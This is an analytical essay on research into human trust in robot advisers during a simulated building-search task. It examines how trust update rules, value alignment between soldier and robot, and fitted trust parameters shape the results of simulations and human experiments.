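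The robot learns this quickly because the simulated soldier behaves according to the same model the robot assumes. The soldier's weights also never change during a mission. A real soldier running out of time might start taking more risks, and the robot's advice would lag until the new evidence outweighed the old. Bhat told Michigan Engineering (2024) that the team next planned to drop the assumption that preferences stay the same.

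### Aligned but distrusted

When a soldier and a robot are both extremely risk-averse, the robot gives exactly the advice that is best under the soldier's own objective, yet the soldier's trust in it still falls. Bhat and colleagues attribute this to the robot planning on expected outcomes while the soldier judges the advice by what actually happened.

If the soldier and the robot both have a health weight of 0.95 and the threat reading is 0.1, going in loses an expected 10 × 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.95 points. Using the vehicle loses 10 × 0.05 = 0.5, so the robot advises the vehicle. If the reading is accurate, nine in ten such buildings contain no threat. At each of those, the soldier sees that using the vehicle lost half a point and going in would have lost nothing, and counts the advice as a failure. At the tenth, which does contain a threat, using the vehicle still loses half a point, but going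 in would have lost 9.5.

Over ten buildings, the advice saves the soldier 4.5 points, but the trust rule records nine failures and one success. It takes no account of the fact that each failure cost half a point while the success saved nine. If every building were like this, trust would eventually settle at

$$\frac{0.1 \times 10}{0.1 \times 10 + 0.9 \times 20} \approx 0.05.$$

Trust is lowest here when threats are rare, because most precautions are then unnecessary. In the table, the cautious pair ends with a trust of 0.27 at a threat level of 0.3 and 0.57 at a threat level of 0.7.

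A second possible cause is that the robot really is overcautious. If the readings for empty and dangerous buildings barely overlap, a reading of 0.1 almost guarantees that the building is empty, and the real chance of a threat is far below one in ten. The soldier would then be right to rate the robot lower. A simulation whose readings matched the real chance of a threat could separate this cause from the effect of judging by outcomes.

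People judge advice partly by outcomes. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) cites earlier experiments in which people rated the same decision as worse when it happened to turn out badly. Some of those experiments made the odds explicit. In the paper's own experiment, 75 people tried to recognise pictures they had seen before. In each trial, they chose a picture, received a recommendation from an imperfect automated aid, made a final choice and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. When a participant first chose correctly and the aid then gave a wrong recommendation, trust fell by an average of 5.0 points if the final answer was wrong and 3.7 if it was right.

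This supports the idea that outcomes affect trust, but not the exact rule used in the simulation. The simulated soldier would lose the same amount of trust in both of those cases, because the rule doesn't depend on what the soldier did. The aid's recommendations were also simply right or wrong, so the experiment can't show how much credit people give to sensible advice that turns out to be unnecessary. The simulated soldier gives such advice no credit. People who buy insurance every year and never make a claim don't usually conclude that the advice to insure was bad, and a real soldier might see the vehicle the same way.

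Bhat and colleagues suggest that, with an extremely risk-averse person, a robot might do better to aim for a middle ground than to align completely. The hand calculation supports this for trust. For a soldier with a weight of 0.95 in the safer town, trust ends at 0.27 if the robot has the same weight, 0.57 if the robot's weight is 0.5, and 0.91 if it is 0.7. But the recommendation depends on the success rule being realistic. If real people give credit for sensible precautions, the robot at 0.7 would take risks the soldier does not want in order to avoid a loss of trust that would not happen.

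The adaptive robot is partly protected from this problem because it uses the mean of its belief as its estimate. The mean rises above 0.91 only when nearly all of the belief is concentrated near 1, so the robot tends not to advise the vehicle everywhere.

### Does alignment matter only when risk is high?

The general finding that a mismatch lowers trust follows almost directly from the model's assumptions. Bhat and colleagues defined success by the soldier's weights and made trust depend on success, so a robot that gives bad advice by those weights has to lose trust. The adaptive and fixed robots tie for soldiers below 0.5 because the penalties are equal. The simulation is more informative about results that nobody deliberately built into it, such as the low trust between two very cautious partners and the small number of overrides the adaptive robot needs. An experiment on people could contradict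 either prediction.

In their discussion of the simulation, Bhat and colleagues claim that value alignment is necessary for trust only when the risks are high. In their conclusion, they make the more cautious claim that even a misaligned robot can have high trust when the risk is low.

Misalignment reduces trust less when threats are rare. For the robot at 0.5 and a soldier above 0.5, the number of failures equals the number of threats, so a town with few threats gives the robot few chances to fail. Trust falls steadily as the threat level rises, with no threshold at which alignment suddenly begins to matter. With the parameters used here, the misaligned robot ends with trust of 0.78 at a threat level of 0.1, compared with 0.91 for a robot whose advice suits the soldier. Above a threat level of 0.2, the misaligned robot ends with less trust than it started with.

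The stronger claim fails when the robot is the more cautious partner. A robot that always advises using the vehicle ends with a trust of 0.11 from a soldier below 0.5, whether threats are rare or common, because that soldier counts every wait as wasted time. With a soldier at 0.7, the same robot does worse in the safer town than in the dangerous one, because it fails whenever a building is empty. A low threat level therefore preserves trust in a robot that takes too many risks, but not in one that takes too few. Bhat and colleagues' map includes low trust for cautious robots paired with risk-taking soldiers, but when they compared adaptive and fixed robots, the only fixed robot they used was one that never advises caution.

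"Risk" in these simulations also refers only to how often threats occur. Bhat and colleagues connect their result to a finding by Lyons and Stokes that people relied more on automation in high-risk situations, and to an argument that trust is necessary only when the possible losses exceed the possible gains. That argument is about how much someone stands to lose, which Chen and colleagues varied by having a robot handle both plastic bottles and a wine glass. In the town search, multiplying the penalties for injuries and delays by ten would change neither the best advice at a single building nor the soldier's verdict on it. Trust would rise and fall exactly as before, so the simulation cannot show whether alignment matters more when an injury is more serious.

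## Did the simulated findings hold with real people?

Bhat and colleagues tested the three strategies on 54 students at the University of Michigan in two experiments. In one, with 24 students, the robot began with a uniform prior over health weights, as the adaptive robot did in the simulation. In the other, with 30 students, it began with a prior that the researchers had fitted to the choices of people they recruited in 2022. The adaptive learner earned much more trust than the other robots in the uniform-prior experiment, but no more than they did in the fitted-prior experiment.

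### The design

Participants played the soldier in a video game with 40 buildings and a 25-minute limit. The soldier lost 5 points of health for meeting a threat without the vehicle, and waiting for the vehicle took about 15 seconds. The screen showed the drone's reading, the average search time with and without the vehicle, and the robot's advice. Bhat and colleagues asked participants to limit harm to the soldier and to finish quickly, but let them decide how much each goal mattered. After every building, the timer paused while participants reported their trust on a slider.

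Everyone completed three missions, one with each strategy, and the order varied between participants so that practice would not favour any strategy. Bhat and colleagues explained in 2023 that they preferred to compare each person with themselves because trust changes so differently from person to person. But a participant who has just had a bad adviser may be generous to the next one, which could widen the differences between strategies.

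Before each mission, participants set a slider to show how much they cared about health relative to time. The researchers used these stated weights to score performance, adding the percentage of health left times the health weight to the percentage of time left times the time weight. After each mission, participants answered questionnaires about their trust, workload and how willing they would be to rely on the robot.

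Each cell below gives the averages for the non-learner, the non-adaptive learner and the adaptive learner, in that order.

| Measure | Fitted prior, 30 people | Uniform prior, 24 people |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust during the mission (0 to 1) | 0.73 / 0.71 / 0.72 | 0.42 / 0.45 / 0.65 |
| Trust after the last building (0 to 1) | 0.81 / 0.76 / 0.76 | 0.33 / 0.35 / 0.64 |
| Trust questionnaire (0 to 100) | 74.2 / 71.1 / 68.3 | 34.5 / 35.0 / 60.6 |
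| Choices that agreed with the advice (out of 40) | 36.0 / 35.3 / 36.0 | 28.2 / 28.7 / 35.6 |
| Willingness to rely on the robot (1 to 7) | 4.34 / 4.10 / 3.70 | 2.16 / 2.38 / 3.58 |
| Workload | 36.9 / 34.5 / 39.0 | 38.2 / 39.8 / 31.1 |
| Team performance | 61.5 / 60.3 / 55.8 | 45.9 / 49.1 / 51.6 |

The uniform-prior result appears in more than one publication, so a reader could easily count it three times. The human study that Bhat and colleagues presented alongside their simulation has the same 24 participants and the same averages on every measure. In their 2023 report, 12 engineering students did the same three missions with the same prior, and the team was collecting more data. Those 12 are probably among the 24, though no publication confirms it. Checking results partway through and then adding participants raises the risk of a chance finding, but the differences in trust among the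 24 are too large for this to matter much.

### When the robot started with no knowledge of the person

In the uniform-prior experiment, 23 of the 40 buildings contained a threat, a threat level of 0.575. The simulation predicted that, at this threat level, a soldier who cares more about health than time would lose trust in a fixed robot but not in an adaptive one. Most people in this task do care more about health, and the prediction was right. The adaptive learner scored significantly higher than each of the other two robots on all three trust measures.

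The size of the drop in trust was also close to the result of the hand calculation in the previous section, which gives a final trust of 0.35 at this threat level for a robot that always advises going in. Participants' final trust averaged 0.33 for the non-learner and 0.35 for the non-adaptive learner. The close match is partly luck, since the trust parameters in the calculation came from an earlier simulated person.

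Trust in the adaptive robot ended at 0.64, lower than the 0.81 that the same calculation suggests. Under the trust rule, 0.64 corresponds to about nine failures in 40 pieces of advice, while the calculation assumed three. The robot may have learned more slowly from real choices than from simulated ones, or people may have blamed it for things that the simulated soldier would have overlooked. Trust also didn't grow over the mission, since its final value is almost the same as its average.

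The two robots that planned by their own weights earned nearly the same trust, although only the non-learner assumed that the person shared its objective. This suggests that the false assumption did little damage by itself, and that people lost trust because the advice was based on the robot's weights instead of their own. Learning someone's preferences only to predict them better barely helped the robot. But Bhat and colleagues do not report how often the two robots gave different advice. If they rarely did, participants could not tell them apart, and trust might differ more in a task with more room for planning.

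Some of the mismatch may have come from different units for health and time rather than different values. In the performance score, an injury lowers health by 5 per cent and the vehicle uses 1 per cent of the time, assuming that the soldier starts with 100 points of health. A participant who weighted the two percentages equally would do best to send for the vehicle at any reading above 0.2. With the simulation's penalties of 10 and 10, a robot with equal weights never recommends the vehicle. Bhat and colleagues state those penalties only for the simulation, so the robot may have used others with people. If it used the same ones, even a participant who left the slider in the middle had good reason to distrust a robot whose health weight was also 0.5.

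### When the robot started close to the person

The 2023 report suggested using data from earlier participants to set the fixed robots' weights, and the fitted-prior experiment followed up on that idea. Both the fitted prior and the new participants favoured health. Participants trusted all three robots about equally, and their final trust in each robot was higher than their average trust in it. This agrees with the simulated finding that trust grows when the robot's weights roughly match the person's.

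For the non-learner, average trust was 0.73 in this experiment and 0.42 in the other. It made the same assumption in both, but the assumption was nearly true with the fitted weights. A designer with good data on a population may therefore lose little by treating everyone as typical of it.

This comparison is between different groups of people, so it is weaker evidence than the comparisons within each experiment. The gap of 0.31 is about six times its standard error, so chance is not a serious explanation. The starting weights explain most of the gap better than the possibility that the group of 24 were less trusting people. If they had been, they should also have trusted the adaptive robot much less than the group of 30 did. Their average trust in it was 0.65, against 0.72 for the group of 30, even though their version had to learn from scratch.

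An average can also hide people whom a typical weight does not suit. Bhat and colleagues note that their participants were fairly alike and came from the same population as the people on whom the prior was based. A participant who cared much more about speed than the others might still have been better off with the adaptive learner, but a few such people would hardly change the mean across 30 participants.

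Participants were less willing to rely on the adaptive learner (with a score of 3.70) than on the non-learner (4.34). The difference was statistically significant, and Bhat and colleagues had not expected it. They suggest that even small adjustments made the robot harder to predict, and that people value predictability in a teammate. This is a guess, because the experiment did not measure predictability.

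*Formulating Reinforcement Learning for Human-Robot Collaboration through Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) offers some support for the simulated findings. It compared agents that automate part of a person's work. Participants reported an average workload of 2.99 with an agent fine-tuned for personalisation and 2.38 with the agent without fine-tuning. The paper attributes the higher workload to a tension between personalisation and predictability.

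Another possible explanation is that the robot learned the wrong preferences from participants' mistakes. If its starting estimate is good, learning can improve it only slightly, while a participant's careless choice can push it away from the right value. The behaviour model makes this worse because it treats an override at a high reading as almost certain proof of a preference.

The difference could also be due to chance. Bhat and colleagues compared the robots on seven measures, and seven independent tests would produce at least one false positive about 30 per cent of the time. However, the adaptive robot also did slightly worse on the questionnaire and performance scores. I would not conclude much from a gap of 0.64 points in one experiment, but it is a reason to doubt that adaptation has no drawbacks.

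### Did people behave like the simulated soldier?

The counts of agreement provide a rough check on the behaviour model, in which a person follows advice with probability $t + (1-t)p$. The check uses a simulated soldier with a health weight of 0.7, the simulation's penalties, the average trust that participants reported, and readings of 0.9 at the 23 dangerous buildings and 0.1 at the other 17.

This simulated soldier agrees with the non-learner about 26 times in 40 if the non-learner always advises going in. The soldier agrees with the adaptive learner about 38 times if the learner gives the same advice at the first three threats and suitable advice after that. The participants agreed with the non-learner 28.2 times on average and with the adaptive learner 35.6 times. The simulated difference is in the right direction but too large, at about 12 agreements instead of 7.

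These counts cannot show whether people followed the advice or would have made the same choices anyway. Bhat and colleagues argue for the second explanation: the screen usually gave participants enough information to decide for themselves, so they acted much the same with every robot, and only the adaptive learner came to recommend what they were already going to do. They suggest that this agreement raised trust and lowered workload. In the behaviour model, by contrast, trust makes people comply.

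Team performance helps to distinguish between the two accounts, because if people follow the advice, it should affect how many injuries they suffer. Under the same assumptions, the simulated soldier walks into about ten threats with the non-learner and two with the adaptive learner. The adaptive learner therefore saves about 40 points of health, adds less than two minutes of waiting, and raises the performance score by about 25 points. The participants' scores rose by only 5.7 points, from 45.9 to 51.6, and the difference was not statistically significant. A 25-point effect would have been hard to miss even with 24 people. Real participants seem to have ignored bad advice more often than their reported trust implies.

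The comparison between experiments supports the model more. Participants scored 61.5 with the non-learner that had fitted weights and 45.9 with the one without them, so bad advice may have done some harm after all. But the two groups could also have differed in skill or in the preferences that determine the score.

In the uniform-prior experiment, participants felt that they performed better with the adaptive learner, and they reported less frustration and a lower workload. The simulation could not have predicted these responses, because the simulated soldier has no workload and no perception of its own performance. *Building trust between humans and robots when managing conflicting objectives*, the University of Michigan's news article about the study, says that team performance improves when the robot adapts, which is a broader claim than this experiment supports.

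### Predictions that the experiments left untested

Bhat and colleagues present the uniform-prior experiment as a check on their simulation, but it covers only one threat level. No evidence from human participants supports their claim that a misaligned robot can keep people's trust when threats are rare. Testing that claim would require using the same robots in a second town where, for example, eight of the 40 buildings contain threats.

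The fitted prior suggests that the experiments also had few people who would put time first. The simulation predicts that such people gain nothing from an adaptive robot that starts at 0.5 and lose trust in a robot that is too cautious. The experiments did not single out extremely cautious people either, who in the simulation distrust a robot that shares their exact weights.

The researchers might be able to test this more directly with data they already have. Participants stated their preferences before every mission, so the researchers could plot each person's trust against the difference between that person's stated weight and the robot's. The simulation predicts that trust would fall in sudden steps at the weights where the advice changes, rather than decline smoothly. The published results compare only the averages for each strategy.

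### Later experiments

The closest independent test is Mason Smith and Wenlong Zhang's study of risk attitudes in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind*. In it, 38 participants each played seven games in which a person and a robot pursue a target together. They rated the robot as less trustworthy when its policy assumed the wrong attitude to risk, and their trust declined over time. This held for both cautious and bold participants, so the study partly fills the gap left by the town search.

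The wrong model hurt team performance in the pursuit game but not clearly in the town search, probably because the robot in the pursuit game makes its own moves. A person can overrule a bad recommendation, but cannot win the pursuit if the robot goes the wrong way. Smith and Zhang excluded eight people who did not adopt the attitude the instructions were meant to produce. This made the comparison cleaner, but the result therefore applies to people who behaved roughly as the researchers intended.

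*Risk-Sensitive Theory of Mind* (Smith and Zhang, 2025) later introduced an agent that works out its partner's attitude to risk during the task. The agent coordinated better than one that assumed a rational partner, but all the partners were simulated.

A robot can also adapt to people while pursuing its own objective. In *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026), participants used a steering wheel and pedals to drive a simulated car beside an automated one that was trying to merge. They completed 20 merges with each of three controllers. One was designed to build trust, one to influence the driver, and an adaptive one to balance the two. The researchers expected the adaptive controller to influence people without losing their trust. It adjusted how strongly it tried to influence the driver, whereas the adaptive learner in the town search adopted the person's own weights.

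The researchers left a fourth controller out of the human study because it was as effective in simulation as the influencing one. But two equally effective controllers can feel different to the person in the other car, so the researchers could have missed a difference in trust.

*If They Disagree, Will You Conform?* (2025) cites the town-search experiments and examines whether people rely more on a robot that is aware of human values. Participants label sets of images that represent such values while robots offer their opinions. Alignment in this study concerns what an image represents rather than how to trade one goal against another, so it is more a related study than a replication of the town search.

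The original team has since turned to preferences that change during a mission. In *Effects of Learning State Dependence of Reward Weights on Trust*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2025) used responses from online workers to learn how reward weights depend on the situation. They then compared a robot that used these changing weights with one that used constant weights, but only in simulation. The robot with changing weights achieved better trust and team performance, though the researchers had set the risk levels so that the two robots' strategies would differ. They describe the work as a starting point for a study with people. Bhat's web page *Publications*, whose latest entries are from 2025, lists no such study and no repeat of the experiments on the three strategies.

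## Where do simulated trust parameters come from, and whom do they represent?

In the 2024 simulation, Bhat and colleagues gave each soldier four trust parameters that they had fitted to a real participant in their 2022 experiment. They set the soldier's reward weights to the values they wanted to test, rather than taking them from the same participant.

The 2022 experiment had 45 adult participants with an average age of 22.8. Each searched 100 houses, which took about 51 minutes, and moved a slider after every house to show how much they trusted the advice. Bhat and colleagues paid them $20 plus a bonus of up to $10 for finishing quickly with a healthy soldier. They told participants that the advice would help them with both goals and that the adviser was imperfect, but not how often it was wrong.

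### Fitting four numbers to a hundred reports

Given four parameters and a record of successes and failures, the trust rule produces a Beta distribution for every house. Fitting means searching for the parameters that make the person's actual reports most probable:

$$(\hat\alpha_0, \hat\beta_0, \hat v_s, \hat v_f) = \arg\max \sum_i \log \mathrm{Beta}\big(t_i;\ \alpha_0 + v_s S_i,\ \beta_0 + v_f F_i\big)$$

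Here $t_i$ is the trust reported after house $i$, and $S_i$ and $F_i$ count the successes and failures up to that point.

The parameters determine both the mean of a person's trust reports and how widely the reports scatter around it. For example, a person with the parameters 6, 4, 1 and 2 (in the order above) has the same mean trust after every house as a person with 60, 40, 10 and 20, but the second person's reports stay about three times closer to the mean.

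For this reason, the four numbers make sense only as a set. If a simulation combined the first person's starting values with the second person's increments, one failure would take trust from 0.6 to 0.2. Because they had little data, Guo and Yang treated the four parameters as independent when they estimated how each varies across people. They list this as a limitation of their study. The 2024 simulation seems to avoid the problem by drawing a whole set at a time.

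In 2022, Bhat and colleagues tested how well the rule predicted each person's trust. They fitted the parameters to the first 20 reports and updated them every five houses. The error was 0.127, or about 13 points on a 100-point slider. Guo and Yang's error was much lower, at 0.072, although they used fewer reports, with ten at the start and then one every ten trials. Their error rose to 0.085 when they used a report only every 25 trials. No reports correct a simulated soldier's trust during a mission, so these errors don't measure how far it may drift from the trust of the person the parameters were fitted to.

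### People who fit the rule and people who don't

Bhat and colleagues sorted the 45 participants into three groups with k-means clustering, which groups people with similar scores. The two scores were the prediction error and the average logarithm of reported trust, which distinguishes people who nearly always report trust close to zero. "Bayesian decision makers" had fairly high trust, which the rule predicted well. "Disbelievers" were also predictable, but their trust stayed low. The trust of "oscillators" swung rapidly and was hard to predict.

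Guo and Yang had found these three types in data from an earlier drone experiment, where four of the 39 participants almost always reported very low trust. A later study of 130 people found the same three types, in groups of 91, 25 and 14.

The number of types may depend on the method and the task. *On Modeling Human Trust in Automation* (McMahon, Akash and colleagues, 2020) used a different clustering method and found that two models described its participants best. It calls the two groups "followers", who are inclined to trust automation, and "preservers", who are not.

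Fitted parameters can represent a disbeliever well. For example, a soldier who starts with an $\alpha$ of 5 and a $\beta$ of 95 has a trust of 0.05, and a success that adds 1 to $\alpha$ raises it only to 0.06, so the soldier will distrust every robot, whatever its objective.

The rule represents oscillators poorly. Suppose someone's reports swing between 0.3 and 0.9 from start to finish. With parameters of 6, 4, 1 and 2 and a robot that succeeds four times in five, the standard deviation of the predicted reports shrinks to about 0.04 after 100 houses, so swings that large would be almost impossible. To make them likely, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ must add up to only about 2 even at the end of the mission. The increments can then be only one or two hundredths, so a failure lowers mean trust by a point or less on the slider. As a result, the participant who may have reacted most strongly to the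 robot is simulated as a soldier who hardly reacts to it and whose reports vary at random.

Bhat has since studied this group. The *Sitemap* of Bhat's website lists a project on oscillators called "Trust Dynamics with Discounting of Performance History". One way to discount history would be to multiply $\alpha$ and $\beta$ by 0.8 before adding each new event. If a success adds 1 to $\alpha$ and a failure adds 2 to $\beta$, a long run of successes would bring $\alpha$ close to 5 and $\beta$ close to zero. One failure would then lower trust from nearly 1 to 0.67, even late in the mission. Under the original rule, if a person started with $\alpha = 6$ and $\beta = 4$ and had seen 50 successes, one failure would lower trust only from 0.93 to 0.90.

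### How far 45 people can stand for others

With so few participants, we can't say how common each type is. If five of the 45 belonged to one type, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its share of the wider population would be about 5 to 24 per cent. For the group of 14 in the study of 130 people, the interval is about 6 to 17 per cent.

This uncertainty also affects the simulated averages. Suppose an adaptive robot raises final trust by 0.5 for everyone except disbelievers, whose trust doesn't change. The average gain is 0.48 if disbelievers make up 5 per cent of the population, but 0.38 if they make up 24 per cent.

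Running more missions doesn't add new people to the sample. Ten thousand draws from the fitted sets repeat each of the 45 participants more than 200 times on average. In the uniform-prior experiment described in the previous section, participants' final trust had a standard deviation of about 0.3. If the 45 people behind the parameters varied as much, their average would have a standard error of about 0.045, however many missions the researchers ran. Error bars calculated from the number of missions would make the result look far more certain than it is.

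The 45 people were also close in age, with a standard deviation of 3.6 years. The simulated soldier's trust is therefore based on that of young adults playing a video game for a small bonus. A real soldier has more to lose from bad advice and might react to it more strongly, or might have training that steadies their trust.

The simulation also exposes these people to much worse robots than the drones in Guo and Yang's data, which were 70 to 90 per cent reliable. A simulated robot that always advises going in fails a cautious soldier at 28 of 40 buildings when the threat level is 0.7. Under the trust rule, the twenty-eighth failure adds as much to $\beta$ as the first, and trust can always recover after enough successes. Real people may be less forgiving. Kalluri cites experiments by Esterwood and Robert in which no apology, denial, explanation or promise fully restored a robot's trustworthiness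 after three violations.

The way the 2022 robot planned its advice may also have affected the parameters. It used the reverse-psychology model. Suppose trust is 0.3 and one action is 5 points better than the other. Under this model, recommending the better action loses 3.5 points on average, because the person will probably do the opposite, while recommending the worse action loses only 1.5. The robot's bonus for gaining trust discouraged such bad advice, but the bonus shrank as the mission went on. People with low trust may therefore have received worse advice than everyone else, especially towards the end, and some apparent disbelievers may have had good reason for their low trust.

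### Whose successes did the researchers count?

A more serious problem is that the parameters were fitted on the assumption that the person and the robot share an objective. Fitting the trust rule requires labelling each piece of advice a success or a failure. In 2022, Bhat and colleagues labelled the advice using one pair of weights for health and time, which they had set themselves, and they reported no separate weights for each participant. The 2024 simulation then used these parameters to study what happens when the person and the robot have different objectives.

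Guo and Yang's data do not have this problem, because their drones succeeded when they correctly reported whether a threat was present. People can agree on whether a report was correct even if they weigh health and time differently.

In the town search, the choice of weights affects only the labels for houses with threats. A label can therefore be wrong only for those houses, and only for participants who rank an injury and a delay differently from the designers.

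Suppose that the designers consider an injury worse than a delay, while one participant considers the delay worse. The participant's true parameters are 6, 4, 1 and 2. Half of the 100 houses contain threats, and the drone gives advice that the designers would call right in 80 of them:

| Advice | Inside the house | Number of houses | By the designers' weights | By the participant's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
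| Vehicle | Threat | 40 | Success | Failure |
| Vehicle | No threat | 10 | Failure | Failure |
| Go in | Threat | 10 | Failure | Success |
| Go in | No threat | 40 | Success | Success |

The designers count 80 successes and 20 failures, but the participant experiences 50 of each. Starting from 0.6, the participant's mean trust ends at

$$\frac{6 + 50 \times 1}{6 + 50 \times 1 + 4 + 50 \times 2} = \frac{56}{160} = 0.35.$$

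To the researchers, trust seems to have dropped sharply even though the robot succeeded four times in five. The trust rule can reproduce this drop only if failures have a very large effect. The participant's $\alpha$ grew by 50, or 0.625 for each of the 80 recorded successes, and their $\beta$ grew by 100, or 5 for each of the 20 recorded failures. A failure therefore seems to count eight times as much as a success, when it actually counts twice as much.

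A full fit would not give exactly these numbers, because it also uses the order of events. That order would show that trust often rose after a recorded failure and fell after a recorded success, so the rule would predict this person's trust poorly.

Now suppose that the simulation gives these increments to a soldier with a health weight of 0.7 and pairs the soldier with a robot that always advises going in. Of the 40 buildings, 12 contain threats. Trust would end at 0.55 with the participant's true increments and at 0.27 with the distorted ones. If the robot's advice always succeeded, trust would end at 0.92 with the true increments and 0.89 with the distorted ones. The distortion therefore increases the trust apparently lost to a mismatch from 0.37 to 0.62.

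The error can also go the other way. Suppose that only 30 houses contain threats, and the drone wrongly tells the participant to go into 20 of them. It advises using the vehicle for the other ten and going in for every empty house. The designers still count 80 successes and 20 failures, but the participant experiences 90 successes and ten failures. Each failure would seem to add 1 to $\beta$ instead of 2, and the participant would look unusually forgiving.

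How much this matters depends on how many participants disagreed with the designers. The prior that Bhat and colleagues later fitted to the 2022 data leaned towards health. If the designers' weights did too, most of the labels were right. But even a few badly distorted sets of trust parameters can turn up in simulated soldiers of every kind, because the simulation can pair any set with any objective.

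Wrong labels might explain why the prediction error was higher in the 2022 study than in Guo and Yang's, despite the extra reports, though the difference in tasks might also explain it. Wrong labels could also affect the grouping, since the participant in the first example might look like a disbeliever or an oscillator. But they can't fully explain these types, because Guo and Yang found the same ones in a task where the reward weights played no part. The 2022 disbelievers also had lower expectations of automation than the other two groups before they started, which suggests a real difference in attitude.

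Trust may also depend on why the advice failed. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025), participants followed a virtual human or robot on a simulated military mission. After they ran into a hazard, the partner explained either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had chosen the fastest route despite the risk. The first explanation restored people's view of the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity, while the second restored only their view of its ability. The results were the same for human and robot partners.

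A misaligned robot in the town search fails because of its priorities, even when it has judged the threat correctly. The simulation uses the same failure parameter for these failures as for mistakes or bad luck. If people realise that the robot gives less weight to their health, they may forgive it less easily than the parameter implies. But they would have to infer this, because the robot does not explain its advice.

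### Separating trust from what people value

The 2024 simulation combines trust parameters from real people with reward weights that those people may never have held. This is reasonable for studying what would happen to a given person's trust if their objective were different, because changing the weights while holding the trust parameters fixed isolates the effect of the weights.

It is less reasonable as a forecast of how real people will respond, because what people value may be linked to how they trust. Suppose a failure adds 4 to $\beta$ for cautious people but only 1 for people who put time first. Everyone starts with an $\alpha$ of 6 and a $\beta$ of 4, and a success adds 1 to $\alpha$. A robot that always advises going in fails a cautious person at 28 of 40 buildings, and their trust ends at 0.13. A simulation that ignores the link gives half of its cautious soldiers the smaller increment,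 and their trust ends at 0.36. The average for cautious soldiers is therefore 0.25, almost twice the true figure.

If cautious people were more forgiving, the simulation would make the opposite error. The 2022 study compared the three groups on personality and attitudes to automation, but not on how they weighed health against time, so it doesn't show which error is more likely. The later experiments could help because they recorded both stated preferences and trust.

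### Other tasks, people and robots

The best evidence that trust parameters can transfer comes from the table-clearing experiment by Chen and colleagues. They used the same model parameters in an online experiment and then with a real robot arm and 20 people aged 21 to 65. With the real arm, planning for trust eliminated interventions on the can and reduced those on the wine glass by 71 per cent, compared with a robot that started with the most valuable objects. The parameters worked for new people and a physical robot, but the task and the robot's behaviour stayed the same, so the experiment doesn't show that they would suit another task.

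Trust can start at a very different level in another task. In Guo and Yang's data, people generally began with a positive view of the drones ($\alpha_0$ was larger on average than $\beta_0$). *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) fitted a model with a hidden high or low trust state to 16 people aged 18 to 61, and estimated a 94 per cent probability that a person would start in the low state. The paper suggests two reasons: the participants' higher median age of 35 and the failures they saw during practice. It pooled everyone's data, so it can't separate the two effects. A hidden low-trust state also differs from a low slider rating. Still, a simulated person with the drone users' first impressions would probably represent these participants poorly.

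Some researchers now use more than one task because they think a single task can make trust look higher or lower than it would be elsewhere. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) tests its robot on two tasks for this reason.

The drone's role changed even within the town search. In 2022, it both scanned the houses and gave the advice, but in the later version it only scans, and a separate agent advises. Chung and Yang (2026), in *System-Wide Trust (SWT)*, found that the presence of a second agent can bias how people rate the first. Some people's ratings of the two moved closer together, fewer people's moved further apart, and some people showed no bias. A person who sees the drone misread a building might therefore trust the adviser less as well, and parameters from the single-drone version would not capture this effect.

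There is much less evidence about culture. The later town-search experiments recruited only Michigan students, and the delivery study recruited only people in the United States. Guo and Yang list culture among the factors known to affect trust at a single moment, but none of these experiments fitted the trust rule in two countries to see whether success and failure affect trust differently between them.

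### Better ways to obtain the parameters

A hierarchical model can help with small samples by estimating individuals and the population together. It pulls each person's estimate towards the group average, most strongly when that person's data are weakest. *Trust in Autonomous Human--Robot Collaboration* (2026) uses this approach, known as partial pooling, to stabilize its estimates across trust questions and sessions in a small pilot study.

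A hierarchical model would also describe how the four trust parameters vary together across the population, so a researcher could draw plausible new simulated people instead of copying the original 45. But it could not represent kinds of people missing from the sample. If nobody over 40 took part, the new simulated people would still represent only people aged 40 or younger.

Researchers can also fit one set of parameters to each group of similar people. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) built models of individuals, clusters and the whole population from the responses of 51 participants, and suggests that the cluster models may be suitable for practical use. However, *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability* (2026) found that the behavioural signs of trust varied in importance from one participant to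 another, and argues for personalised models.

The problem of assuming a shared objective calls for fitting trust and the objective jointly. For each person, the fit would look for the trust parameters $\theta$ and the health weight $w$ that best explain both the trust reports and the choices:

$$\max_{\theta,\,w}\ \prod_i \mathrm{Beta}\big(t_i;\ \alpha_i(\theta, w),\ \beta_i(\theta, w)\big)\ P(a_i \mid w,\ \text{advice}_i,\ t_{i-1})$$

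Here $a_i$ is the person's choice at house $i$, and $t_{i-1}$ is the trust they reported just before choosing. The weight appears in both parts because it affects which advice counts as a success and what the person chooses.

Bhat and colleagues could try a simpler version on the 2022 data. Leaving ties aside, a person's successes can be labelled in only two ways, depending on whether an injury or a delay counts as worse. They could fit the trust rule to each participant under both labellings and see which predicts the reports better. In the first example above, the correct labelling would predict them much better, because trust would fall after advice to use the vehicle and rise after advice to go in.

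Joint fitting would not solve every problem. Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) showed in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* that people's feedback also reflects their beliefs about how the world works, and that standard methods can mistake a false belief for a preference. For example, a participant who thinks the drone exaggerates threats would rarely use the vehicle and might seem not to care about health. Asking participants how likely they think a threat is would help distinguish their beliefs from their preferences.

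The most direct improvement would be for Bhat and colleagues to collect trust ratings from a wider sample of online workers, as they did for reward weights in 2025. Kalluri instead checked a simulation against a meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues, which combines results from many experiments. The simulated influences on trust were in roughly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.83, but only four of the eight effects fell within the range found in people. The simulation also failed to reproduce the usual finding that failures affect trust more than successes do. The benchmark ratio of the two effects was 1.5, while the simulated ratios ranged from 0.07 to 0.55. Even good agreement with a meta-analysis would be a weak check on the soldier, because averages across experiments do not show how one person's trust changes from building to building.

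A stricter check would use people whose data played no part in the fitting. Guo and Yang came close by leaving out one participant at a time and estimating the population from the other 38, but they still used that participant's first ten reports, and one in ten after that, to predict the rest. To test a simulation, researchers should generate a group of simulated people from the old data alone, expose them to the same successes and failures as the new participants, and compare the whole spread of trust in the two groups, including how many people end with almost none.

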